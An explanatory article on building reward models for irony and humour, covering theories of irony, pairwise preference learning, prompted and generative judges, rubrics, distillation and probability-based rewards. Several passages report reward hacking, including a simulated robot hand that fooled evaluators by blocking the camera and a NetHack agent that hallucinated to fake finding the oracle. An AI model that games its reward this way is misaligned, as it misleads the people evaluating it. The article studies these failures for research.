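# Language-model reward signals for irony, humour and other concepts that cannot be written as rules

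## What is a reward model, and why can irony not be written as a rule?

A reward model is trained to give numerical scores to another AI system's outputs, such as paragraphs of text. The other system is then trained to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Developers use reward models when they can't write down what they want as a formula. Irony and humour are clear examples. Most adults can tell when a remark is ironic, but nobody has written a rule that can. A pretrained language model is a neural network trained to predict text, using a very large collection that includes many jokes and ironic remarks, along with people's reactions to them. It is less clear whether this training is enough to make a usable reward for irony.

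Reward models are used in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system improves by trial and error. The system, called the *policy*, observes something, acts, and receives a number called the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions with high rewards more likely, whether or not the reward measures the right thing. For a chess program, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For a language model, the observation is a user's request, the action is the text it writes, and the reward is a score for that text.

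In chess, the rules settle who won. Engineers in control theory also usually had a goal that a formula could state, such as using the least energy, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to that field. No such rule or formula can score a written joke. RLHF, the technique behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, uses a reward model instead. Crowdworkers compare pairs of texts, and developers train the reward model on their choices until it can rate any piece of text. The developers then train the language model to score well on that reward model.

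### What irony and humour are

Verbal irony is a remark whose surface meaning differs from its intended point, made by a speaker who wants the audience to notice the difference. That intention separates irony from lying, because a liar also says something other than what they believe but hopes nobody notices. Situational irony, such as a fire station burning down, needs no speaker and is a different subject.

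When an airline cancels the last flight and a traveller in the queue says, "Wonderful. I was hoping to spend the night at the airport," the remark is verbal irony. Sarcasm, which everyday English doesn't clearly distinguish from irony, also ridicules a target. The traveller's remark is only ironic if made to a stranger with a shrug, but it is probably sarcastic if made to the airline's clerk.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners understand such remarks. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) proposed that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate by following certain maxims: give as much information as the exchange needs, don't say what you believe to be false, be relevant, and be clear. A speaker who blatantly breaks a maxim, without appearing to want to mislead anyone, *flouts* it and leaves listeners to work out why. In Grice's example, X has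 betrayed A's secret to a business rival, and A says to people who know this that X is a fine friend. They can see that A doesn't believe it, and A knows they can. Unless the remark is pointless, A must mean some closely related claim, most obviously the opposite.

Reversing the literal meaning works for "Wonderful", but less well for the rest of what the traveller says. The opposite of "I was hoping to spend the night at the airport" is that she was not hoping to, which is true but obvious, and leaves out that she is complaining.

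A rival account starts from the speaker's attitude. Sperber and Wilson (1981) first set it out in English in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*. They treat irony as a kind of echo, in which the speaker repeats a thought while showing that she rejects it. The thought may belong to a particular person or an imaginary one, or it may be a wish that everybody shares. In *Irony and relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1998) read the exclamation "Oh great. That's nice." as an echo of the general desire for things to turn out well, spoken when they plainly haven't. The traveller's "Wonderful" fits that pattern, and her second sentence echoes a hope that almost no passenger would have.

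Critics objected that the source of the echo is often vague, and a notion of echo that includes universal wishes does seem broad enough to fit anything. Sperber and Wilson answer with a case that their theory excludes. John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament, and Mary says, "John was certainly knocked out early." The remark is ironic if one of her listeners had predicted an early defeat. If nobody had expected or wanted one, it fails as irony because there is no thought to echo. The theory also explains why ironic speakers blame through apparent praise far more often than they praise through apparent blame. They can always echo hopes for a good outcome, but they can echo the expectation of a bad one only if somebody held it.

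In *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, Wilson (2006) compares the echoic account with one in which the speaker pretends to perform a speech act and expects the audience to see through the pretence. On that view, the traveller is pretending to be a delighted guest. Some theorists have found the two accounts impossible to tell apart.

Humour overlaps with irony, but much irony is bitter rather than funny. The leading approach, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humor* (2006), treats humour as a response to incongruity, a term broad enough to include ambiguity, logical impossibility, irrelevance and inappropriateness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes an experiment by Lambert Deckers that fits this view. People lifted a series of weights that looked identical. The first several weighed the same, but the next was much heavier or lighter,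 and most people laughed when they lifted it. This result is hard to explain with the older superiority theory, in which laughter expresses a sudden sense of being better than someone, because the experiment gave people nobody to feel better than.

Incongruity alone can't explain humour, however. A cancelled flight upsets expectations as thoroughly as an odd weight does, but it isn't funny. McGraw and Warren, in *Benign Violations*, propose that people are amused by a violation that they see, at the same moment, as harmless. They investigated three conditions that can make it harmless: an alternative norm on which the situation is acceptable, weak commitment to the norm at stake, and psychological distance. So the traveller's remark may amuse the queue but not the passenger who will now miss a funeral. Kant and Norman (2019), in *You Must Be Joking!*, argue that the theory needs to separate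 the joke-teller's perspective from the listener's and account for the social distance between them. If they are right, a scorer given only the text of a joke is missing part of what makes it funny. Philosophers have been proposing theories of humour for 2,500 years, but there is still little consensus among them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Trying to write the rule

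A computer can't run any of these theories as they stand. The obvious rule to try is that a positive word plus a bad situation means irony. A program with a list of positive words and a list of misfortunes will classify the traveller's remark correctly, since "wonderful" is on the first list and cancelled flights are on the second.

Now the clerk hands a hotel voucher to the next man in the queue, and he says, "Wonderful, thank you." There is a positive word and a cancelled flight, and he means it. The rule wrongly counts him as ironic. At two in the morning another passenger, lying on the terminal floor under her coat, says to her husband, "We may be a little late." The remark contains no positive word, so the rule misses it, though it is as dry as anything people said in the terminal that night. (Grice lists understatement separately from irony, with the example of a man who has broken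 up all the furniture and whom someone describes as "a little intoxicated". Other writers count it as one of irony's forms.)

A programmer could try to patch the rule. The voucher is good news, so the program could track what each remark is about. It would then handle the man in the queue correctly, but a ten-year-old who loves aeroplanes could say the traveller's exact words about the same cancelled flight and mean them. The program therefore needs information about what the speaker wants and believes. Even with that information, a rule that defines irony as saying something you don't believe would count lies as irony and miss ironic remarks that are true. Sperber and Wilson discuss a mother who looks into her child's filthy bedroom and says, ironically but truthfully, that she loves children who keep their rooms clean.

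Irony does not need positive wording either. In another of their cases, a woman learns that her husband has fiddled his travelling expenses and bought her a present. She is pleased with him, but she words her response as a reproach: "You're so naughty."

Even a rule that only labels remarks as ironic or not ironic is doubtful. Sperber and Wilson reject a clear-cut boundary between ironic and sincere remarks, because attitudes come in indefinitely many shades. Their example is Mark Antony's speech in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, where he repeats that Brutus is an honourable man and the same sentence becomes more ironic each time.

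A rule may still be possible, since Grice held that listeners must be able to work out what a speaker implies, and he sketched the general pattern of the reasoning. But he said the listener needs many things, including the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the knowledge that both parties have all this and know that they do. He also allowed that the list of possible explanations for a remark may be open, in which case what the speaker implies is partly indeterminate. The steps of the reasoning are easy to state, but nearly all the difficulty is in the inputs, which a rule over words and events doesn't have. A person has them, and a language model may have some of them.

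### Learning a score from comparisons

People who can't state a rule can still choose between two examples. A label that records which of two outputs someone preferred is called a *pairwise preference*. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that a reward model could learn from these labels with little enough human effort to be practical for training modern neural networks. They asked people to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari video games, because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Training the reward model to predict comparisons also worked much better than training it to predict scores on the robot tasks, but neither had a consistent advantage on the Atari games.

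A comparison doesn't say how good either output is, so something has to connect choices to scores. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. If output $A$ has score $r_A$ and output $B$ has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

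For a robot, each score is a sum of predicted rewards over the moments of a clip. A text usually gets a single number. When a person has in fact preferred $A$, the reward model incurs the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(A \succ B),$$

which is small if the model gave the person's choice a high probability and large if it didn't. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all the labelled pairs.

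Suppose a reward model scores two attempts at an ironic remark about the cancelled flight, giving 1.2 to the traveller's sentence and 0.4 to "Oh great, great, great, a cancelled flight." The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the traveller's version is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. The loss is $-\ln 0.69$, about 0.37, if the person does prefer it, and $-\ln 0.31$, about 1.17, if the person picks the other one. In both cases training adjusts the gap between the scores, with a strength proportional to the probability that the model gave to the rejected remark. That probability is 0.31 after the right prediction and 0.69 after the wrong one, more than twice as large, so a reward model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong.

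The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to both would change nothing, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. The difference also doesn't show why people disagree. A gap of 0.8 fits a group in which 69 out of 100 judges firmly prefer the traveller's remark, but it also fits one in which all 100 lean slightly towards it and would each choose it 69% of the time. That lost information matters for humour, because an audience can split into people who love a joke and people who can't stand it.

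In the original experiments, people could mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one option is far better.

### The backflip

Their best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The simulator had no reward for backflips, and the robot began by moving at random. From time to time a person watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. Each choice updated the reward model, and the policy trained on the new reward while more clips went out for comparison. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning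 from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. Nobody could have scored all of that by hand, but the reward model could after training on less than an hour of human judgments.

The post describes a backflip as simple to judge but challenging to specify. According to a footnote, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function themselves, a short formula that multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a factor that grows with its height and a few smaller terms. The formula worked, though the flip was less elegant. The backflip was therefore awkward to specify but not impossible, although people have since cited it as a goal that nobody could write down.

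A programmer can read rotation and height from a simulator as numbers, but irony depends on what a traveller believes and whose hopes she is echoing, which no instrument measures. A network trained from scratch on 900 comparisons of ironic remarks would presumably have little chance of inferring such things, which is the main reason to start from a pretrained language model.

The learned reward also went wrong in some of the same experiments. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.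 This fooled the human evaluators, and the researchers had to add visual cues for depth.

A reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people want. *Reward hacking* happens when a policy earns reward through features that do not make its output better in the intended sense, as the robot hand did. *Overoptimisation* is training against a proxy reward past the point where true quality begins to fall. Both could happen with irony. A reward model might learn something close to the crude rule about positive words and bad situations, and judge human-written remarks well with it. A policy trained against that model could then score highly by attaching "Wonderful" to every misfortune it mentions.

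### Four questions about an irony reward

"Understanding irony" covers several separate abilities that a reward depends on, and a language model could have some of them without the others.

1. **Can the model recognise the concept?** Recognition means putting the right label on a remark: the traveller is being ironic, and the man with the hotel voucher is not.
2. **Can it rank instances as people do?** A reward has to put ten ironic remarks about the same cancelled flight in order, from the one that makes the queue laugh to the one that makes it wince. A model could label all ten correctly and still have no idea which is best. The usual measure is *static accuracy*, how often a reward model agrees with people's preference labels on a fixed set of texts.
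3. **Does the score hold up when a policy trains against it?** People wrote the texts in a fixed test set for reasons of their own. A policy in training drifts towards whatever scores well, including text that no person would have written and that no test set contains.
4. **Does any of this improve with scale?** A larger language model may make better guesses about what a speaker believes and wants. A larger policy may also be better at finding the flaws in a score, so recognition could improve with size while resistance to reward hacking does not.

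Far more studies have tested whether models recognise irony than have used irony as a training reward. The closest evidence on what happens during training mostly concerns jokes and creative writing.

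## How can a reward be drawn out of a pretrained language model?

A pretrained language model gives probabilities for the next word, but a reward is a single number for a whole text. There are at least six ways to get a reward from such a model, and they differ in how much human judgment they need and in what a policy could exploit.

Suppose a user asks the policy for an ironic remark about a cancelled flight, and the policy produces three candidates:

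- "Wonderful. I was hoping to spend the night at the airport."
- "Oh great, great, great, a cancelled flight."
- "This is so annoying."

Most people would presumably rank them in that order, since the second is ironic but laboured and the third isn't ironic. All the scores and probabilities for airport remarks below are invented.

### Why predicting text helps

Somebody posts the traveller's sentence on a forum, and the first reply is "Ugh, which airline?" A network that processed the sentence as sincere would have put its probability on something like "Enjoy your stay!", and training would penalise it. Because sincere and ironic uses of "wonderful" get different replies, training on many such exchanges favours different internal states for the two, without anyone having to label the irony.

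An early test of this idea used emojis, which writers add to their own words as a kind of reaction. Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict which of 64 common emojis appeared in each of 1.246 billion tweets (*Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*). The same network then achieved state-of-the-art results on eight benchmarks for sentiment, emotion and sarcasm.

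Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tested what language models have learned before they are tuned to be helpful. Each test item gives a short conversation with two possible replies. For example, asked "Are you going to the gym?", one colleague answers that he has been slacking off and needs to catch up, and the other answers, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what each speaker intends and why someone would choose that wording over the other. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten against reference answers that GPT-4o had written and three human annotators had approved. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored about 6 after pretraining alone, and those that had also had preference training generally scored 8 or more.

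Some of that gain may come from style, since a tuned model writes more like the GPT-4o references, although human ratings on a subset correlated well with GPT-4.1's scores. Yu and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier yes-or-no test, in which only models tuned on example instructions clearly beat guessing. Pretrained models therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about what speakers mean, though the way they are asked affects how much of it shows in their answers.

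### A scalar output layer trained on comparisons

Before a language model produces its next-word probabilities, it computes a long list of numbers for the text so far, called the *hidden representation*. A scalar reward model keeps the network up to that point and replaces the final layer with one that returns a weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle,$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the response, $h_{x,y}$ the hidden representation of both together, and $u$ a list of weights. People compare pairs of responses, and training adjusts $u$, and usually the rest of the network too, with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains why developers usually start from a large language model here: it comes with the semantic understanding that the task needs.

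This simplified example uses representations with only three entries, which measure how far the speaker's meaning is from her literal words, how unexpected the wording is, and how repetitive it is. Real representations have thousands of entries without clear meanings. The traveller's remark has the representation (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) and the "great, great, great" remark has (0.7, 0.2, 0.8). With weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, their scores are again 1.2 and 0.4. "This is so annoying", at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), scores 0.1.

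Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one labelled comparison changes the score of a response outside the training data. If training adjusts only the weights $u$, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\text{new}},\ h_{+} - h_{-} \rangle.$$

Here $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the representations of the preferred and rejected responses, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $g$ is the probability the reward model had assigned to the rejected response. Suppose a person prefers the traveller's remark to "great, great, great", and $h_+ - h_-$ is (0.2, 0.6, −0.6). A new remark, "Lovely. I've always wanted to see Gate 14 at dawn", has the representation (0.9, 0.9, 0.1). Its dot product with $h_+ - h_-$ is positive (0.66), so its score goes up even though it shares almost no words with the preferred remark.

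This is the method's main attraction for irony, and it depends entirely on the representation. If most of the winning remarks in the data open with "Wonderful", training can put weight on whichever entry of the representation tracks that word. The method also needs more human labels than most other methods. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so a reward model has to extrapolate further as the policy changes.

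### A prompted judge

The simplest approach is to describe the goal in words and ask a general language model whether an output meets it. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie et al., 2023) did this with a version of GPT-3. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective, a written account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether that met the objective. A small program converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm used to train the agent.

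"Reward Design with Language Models" tested GPT-3 as a source of reward on three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the agent accepts or rejects. GPT-3 had to infer a user's preference, such as rejecting any share below 30%, from ten examples or from one example with an explanation. In four small matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, it had to pick the outcomes that fit a well-known idea, such as equality or greatest total welfare, without any examples. In Deal or No Deal, an agent negotiated over books, hats and balls in a particular style, which GPT-3 had to recognise from three examples with explanations.

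| Task | Correct reward labels: GPT-3 | Correct reward labels: baseline | Agent accuracy: GPT-3 reward | Agent accuracy: baseline | Agent accuracy: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Deal or No Deal | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

For the matrix games, the baseline is GPT-3 without a stated objective. For the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation, it is a small model trained on the same examples. The small model did about as well as GPT-3 with ten Ultimatum Game examples, but it needed hundreds more examples than GPT-3 to match it on the negotiation. With a single Ultimatum Game example, GPT-3 performed adequately only if the example included an explanation. Removing the explanation cut its labelling accuracy by about 32%.

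These results are less relevant to irony than they look, because Kwon and colleagues chose objectives that a rule can define so that they had a true reward to check against. "Versatile", for example, meant never making the same proposal twice. Their pilot study is more relevant. Ten people each picked a negotiating style, in some cases one of their own such as "polite" or "ambitious", and said whether three sample negotiations showed it and why. They later rated an agent trained on their explanations at 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, against 1.56 for an agent trained with the yes and no labels reversed. The method worked without a written definition of "polite", though an agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat.

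In the matrix games, the agents were right more often than the judge that trained them. An agent had to find only one acceptable outcome, while the judge had to identify outcomes without including any wrong ones. With irony, a judge that misses many good remarks could still train a policy to write one kind well. But if the judge accepts even one kind of bad remark, the policy could learn to write that instead.

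A prompted judge, asked whether each candidate is ironic, might answer yes, yes and no, giving rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Those rewards would not move a policy from "great, great, great" towards the traveller's version. Asking for marks out of ten could separate them, but the marks would then depend on the judge's taste and the wording of the question. Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-3 was fairly robust to rewording in one negotiation style, and that the quality of the explanations mattered most. Pan and colleagues list two other known biases of AI judges: *position bias*, where the order of the options affects the verdict, and *self-preference bias*, where a judge favours its own output. Self-preference bias is a worry whenever the judge and the policy are versions of the same model.

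### A generative reward model

Kwon and colleagues suggested replacing the 0-or-1 reward with the probabilities that the model gives to its answer words. A *generative reward model* can do this, with training for the job. In its simplest form, the network reads the request, the response and a question such as "Is this a good ironic remark?", and the reward is the probability of the next word being "Yes":

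$$r(x, y) = \pi(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, \text{question}).$$

The three airport remarks might get 0.92, 0.71 and 0.05, which ranks them. Razin and colleagues also tested this type and found that their main conclusions about scalar reward models held for it.

Other versions write out an assessment before the verdict. The assessment can include facts that a quick answer might miss, such as that the traveller had bought a ticket and so presumably wanted to leave. DeepSeek-GRM, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), is designed to score single responses, pairs or larger sets across many domains, and to improve with more computation. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles and critiques, samples several verdicts for the same response and combines them by voting, and also filters the verdicts.

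Suppose five critiques of the traveller's remark give it 8, 8, 9, 8 and 3, and the 3 comes from a literal reading. The average is 7.2, and a filter that discards the literal reading raises it to 8.25. But if the model always takes a certain kind of dry remark literally, all five critiques will make the same mistake and voting won't help. A written critique doesn't guarantee a sound verdict either. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that language models produce reasoning full of inconsistencies and often fail to act on correct knowledge they have.

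Humans again contribute mostly preference labels, and researchers have tried to reduce how many are needed. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a generative reward model on a large amount of unlabelled data, then fine-tunes it on labelled data. Its successor, *GRAM-R²*, describes the heavy reliance on labelled preferences as a fundamental challenge for the field, and uses self-training to produce a model that reasons about its rewards.

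### A rubric

A rubric splits the judgment into separate criteria. A judge gives the response a mark $s_i$ on each one, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x, y).$$

A criterion such as "listeners can tell that the speaker doesn't mean it" leaves the difficult judgment to the language model that applies it, so a list of such criteria still doesn't supply the missing rule for irony. DeepSeek-GRM does something similar, but it writes its own principles instead of using a list written by a person.

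Suppose the reward is the sum of four scores, each out of ten, for how well a remark meets these criteria: the speaker doesn't mean what she says, listeners can tell, the remark is about the cancellation, and the wording is fresh. The traveller's remark scores 9, 8, 9 and 7, a total of 33. The policy then produces "Wonderful, by which I mean terrible. I was hoping to spend the night at the airport, which of course I wasn't." This scores 9, 10, 9 and 5, which is also 33. The explanation spoils the remark, but the total doesn't fall because the extra clarity makes up for the stale wording.

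Multiplying the marks, or taking the lowest, would make it harder for high marks on some criteria to make up for a low mark on another, but one mistakenly low mark could then give a good remark a low reward. People supply far less for a rubric than for a scalar reward model, perhaps only a page of criteria and weights, but they have to anticipate how the criteria interact. With a rubric, a person can also read the separate marks and see which criterion a policy is exploiting.

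### Distilling a large model's preferences

Running a very large judge model on every output of a policy during training is slow and expensive. Distillation avoids this by collecting the large model's judgments once and training a smaller reward model to reproduce them. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did this for NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. About 10% to 20% of the game's screens show a short text message, such as "The door opens."

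They began with recorded games, using only what appeared on screen. Llama 2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, received pairs of messages with instructions to summarise what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and then choose the first, the second or neither. A small network then learned to score single messages from these choices, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[c{=}1]\ln P(A \succ B) + \mathbb{1}[c{=}2]\ln P(B \succ A) + \mathbb{1}[c{=}\varnothing]\,\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)\big)\Big].$$

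$P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability and $c$ is Llama's choice. The last term counts "neither" as half a vote for each message, as Christiano and colleagues did with human ties. Before using the scores, Klissarov and colleagues set low ones to zero and reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in a game, so that the agent couldn't gain much reward by triggering the same one repeatedly.

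An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score, survived longer and killed more monsters than one trained on the score itself. Changing the prompt also changed the agent's behaviour. Adding a preference for agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold, and adding one for agents that engage in combat led to 150% more kills.

The failure came in a task where the agent earns a reward for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. The agent trained on both Motif's reward and the game's oracle reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until that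 monster happened to look like the oracle. The agent received the reward because the game's check for success was based on appearance.

The agent here exploited the game's own reward. Motif's reward taught it the survival skills it needed to do so, and agents trained on the oracle reward alone never found the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*: two rewards that lead to good behaviour separately lead to bad behaviour when combined. A slightly reworded prompt to Llama, with nearly the same meaning, produced an agent that went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. D'Oro, in *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*, also stresses that the exploit emerged only with some wordings. That seems more worrying for anyone designing a reward, since nobody could have told from the two prompts which one would lead to the exploit.

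For irony, distillation would need almost no human labels, but the small student model would learn the large model's preferences, even where they differ from people's. Suppose 69% of people prefer the traveller's remark to "great, great, great", a score gap of 0.8 as before. If the large model chooses the remark nine times out of ten, the student learns a gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. This gap is far too large, and the error can't be detected from the student's training data. A student that has to score any ironic remark would also probably need to be a pretrained language model itself. Motif's student was a small network that read messages letter by letter, which is enough for a game with a limited stock of messages.

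### The model's own probabilities

The last approach uses the probability that a language model gives to a response as the reward, so it needs no judge and no new labels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that training on next-word prediction already produces a reward function, which they call the *endogenous reward*.

Their argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of expert behaviour and asks what reward the expert must have been pursuing. One version looks for a function $Q(s, a)$ that rates each possible next token $a$ (a word or piece of a word) after the text so far, $s$. It chooses the $Q$ that maximises the sum, over all the expert's tokens, of

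$$Q(s, a) - \alpha \ln \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s, a')/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Divide by $\alpha$, and this is the logarithm of the probability that a language model with output scores $Q$ gives to the expert's token. Ordinary language-model training maximises the same thing, so the output scores of a trained model already solve the problem. Converting them into a reward for each token and adding up over a whole response gives

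$$R(x, y) = \alpha \ln \pi(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

The term $V(x)$ depends only on the request, so it drops out when two responses to one request compete. Whichever is more probable wins.

The derivation is correct, but inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the examples show optimal or near-optimal behaviour. That is reasonable for a chess grandmaster's games. A language model's examples are all the text in its training data, and most people who complain online about a cancelled flight aren't trying to be witty, or try and fail. Li and colleagues themselves note that responses that occur often in the training data get a higher reward.

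The method still did well in their tests. On RM-Bench, a test of static accuracy, it averaged 70.2% without any reward training. The best of four purpose-trained reward models got 70.1%, and the best prompted alternative on the same underlying model got 64.6%. The method was far ahead on chat but behind the best trained models on mathematics and code. But the underlying model had already been tuned to follow instructions, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the result. Instructions in the prompt could also change which responses scored highly, which matters for irony because a request for dry wit makes dry wit more probable. Used as a training reward, the method raised a mathematics model's average over five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Li and colleagues show that repeating the process brings no further gain, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward that would be extracted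 from it. They also warn that a model could reinforce its own biases.

In the airport example, "This is so annoying" has a total log-probability of −4.8 and the traveller's remark has −18.7. Much of that gap comes from length, since every extra word lowers the total. But the dull remark also has the higher average per word, at −1.2 compared with −1.7.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found this in real creative and practical writing and called it *triviality bias*. A policy earns the highest average log-probability at any point by choosing the most likely token, so training pushes it towards stock phrases. They had three language models pick out the brilliant sentences in 10,000 texts and computed the reward for every sentence. The brilliant sentences averaged −1.11 and the ordinary ones −1.08. The difference is tiny, but a reward for good writing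 should be much higher for the brilliant sentences.

Training on it nevertheless improved most of their writing scores a little. On literature and arts, for example, the score rose from 63.1 to 64.6, though one test of creative text generation fell slightly. Probability does seem to track something useful, perhaps coherence, as long as training doesn't push too hard. Their correction compares a general model $\pi_b$ with a specialist $\pi_s$, which is the same model after fine-tuning on good writing. Each token earns

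$$\ln \pi_s + k\,(1 - \pi_s)^{\lambda} \ln \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b},$$

where $k$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. The second part rewards tokens that are more typical of the specialist than of the general model, and it fades for tokens that were nearly certain anyway. Say fine-tuning on ironic writing raises the probability of "hoping" in the traveller's remark from 0.02 to 0.10 and lowers that of "annoying" from 0.30 to 0.20. On log-probability alone, "annoying" wins by −1.61 to −2.30. With $k$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1, "hoping" wins by −0.85 to −1.93. In the experiments, the correction put the brilliant sentences ahead and raised the literature and arts score to 67.8, though language models judged that as well. It also brings people back in, because somebody has to collect the good writing.

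A related family of rewards uses the confidence of the policy being trained. One of these, *self-certainty*, measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. This is riskier than using a frozen scorer, because the policy can raise its reward just by becoming more certain. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards of this kind eventually collapse whatever the training settings. Rewarding probability led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy (concentrated predictions) led to repetition. In *Two is better than one* (2026), self-certainty on its own ended in templates of about 100 tokens. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs on two small models in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell to zero. Collapse may be harder to notice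 with irony than with mathematics, where wrong answers are easy to detect, because a policy that had settled on one ironic template might look fine for some time to anyone who read only a few outputs.

### Why implicit reward models generalise worse

Probabilities can also serve as a reward after training on human preferences. An *implicit reward model* scores a response by how much more probable it has become since training began:

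$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original and $\beta$ is a constant. Direct preference optimisation, a popular way to tune language models without a separate reward model, trains this kind of score. Razin and colleagues compared it with the scalar type, which they call *explicit*. The two can share the same starting model, the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry loss, and differ only in how they compute the score.

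Implicit models can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This rules out one explanation for their weaker results, which was that they had to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested it on a graph puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model told right from wrong solutions 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but produced no correct solutions itself.

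Their own explanation is that implicit models depend more on the exact tokens. Suppose people prefer the traveller's remark, and training raises the probability of "Wonderful" as an opening. Probabilities must add up to one, so other openings become less likely. If "Lovely" drops from 0.04 to 0.02, with $\beta = 1$ that word contributes $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69, to the score of the remark about Gate 14. Training has lowered the score of a remark that is ironic in the same way. An explicit model would have raised that score, because it represents the two remarks similarly.

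Razin and colleagues demonstrated the effect using responses that either agreed or disagreed with a statement. Both types of model learned perfectly to prefer agreement. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models stayed perfect and the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the preference. The difference was smaller with ordinary chat data. Explicit models scored 75% and implicit models 65% on new examples of the same kind, and 67% and 60% on paraphrased or translated ones. On mathematics and code, which neither type had trained on, the implicit models did better, scoring 72% to the explicit models' 62%. The case for explicit models is therefore strongest when the training labels are about irony itself and the policy keeps producing new wordings of it.

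The perfect score on paraphrases may not carry over to irony, because rewording almost always preserves agreement but often loses the wit. "I had wanted to stay at the airport overnight, so this is good" means the same as the traveller's remark but is much less funny. A reward for irony has to change sharply when rewording affects the wit and stay about the same when it doesn't. An experiment about agreement can't show whether either type of model produces such a reward.

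## Can language models recognise irony?

Language models can recognise clear cases of irony about as well as people can, and GPT-4 could already do so in 2023. Internet posts are harder, and general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025 labelled about 70% of them correctly. Much stronger models have since replaced those, and some of the apparent mistakes were probably errors in the labels.

### An early comparison with people

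Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. One test, on irony, used twelve short stories, each ending with a remark that was ironic in one version and sincere in the other. The people and models had to say whether the speaker believed the remark. Fifty people took this test, and each model took it 15 times in separate chats.

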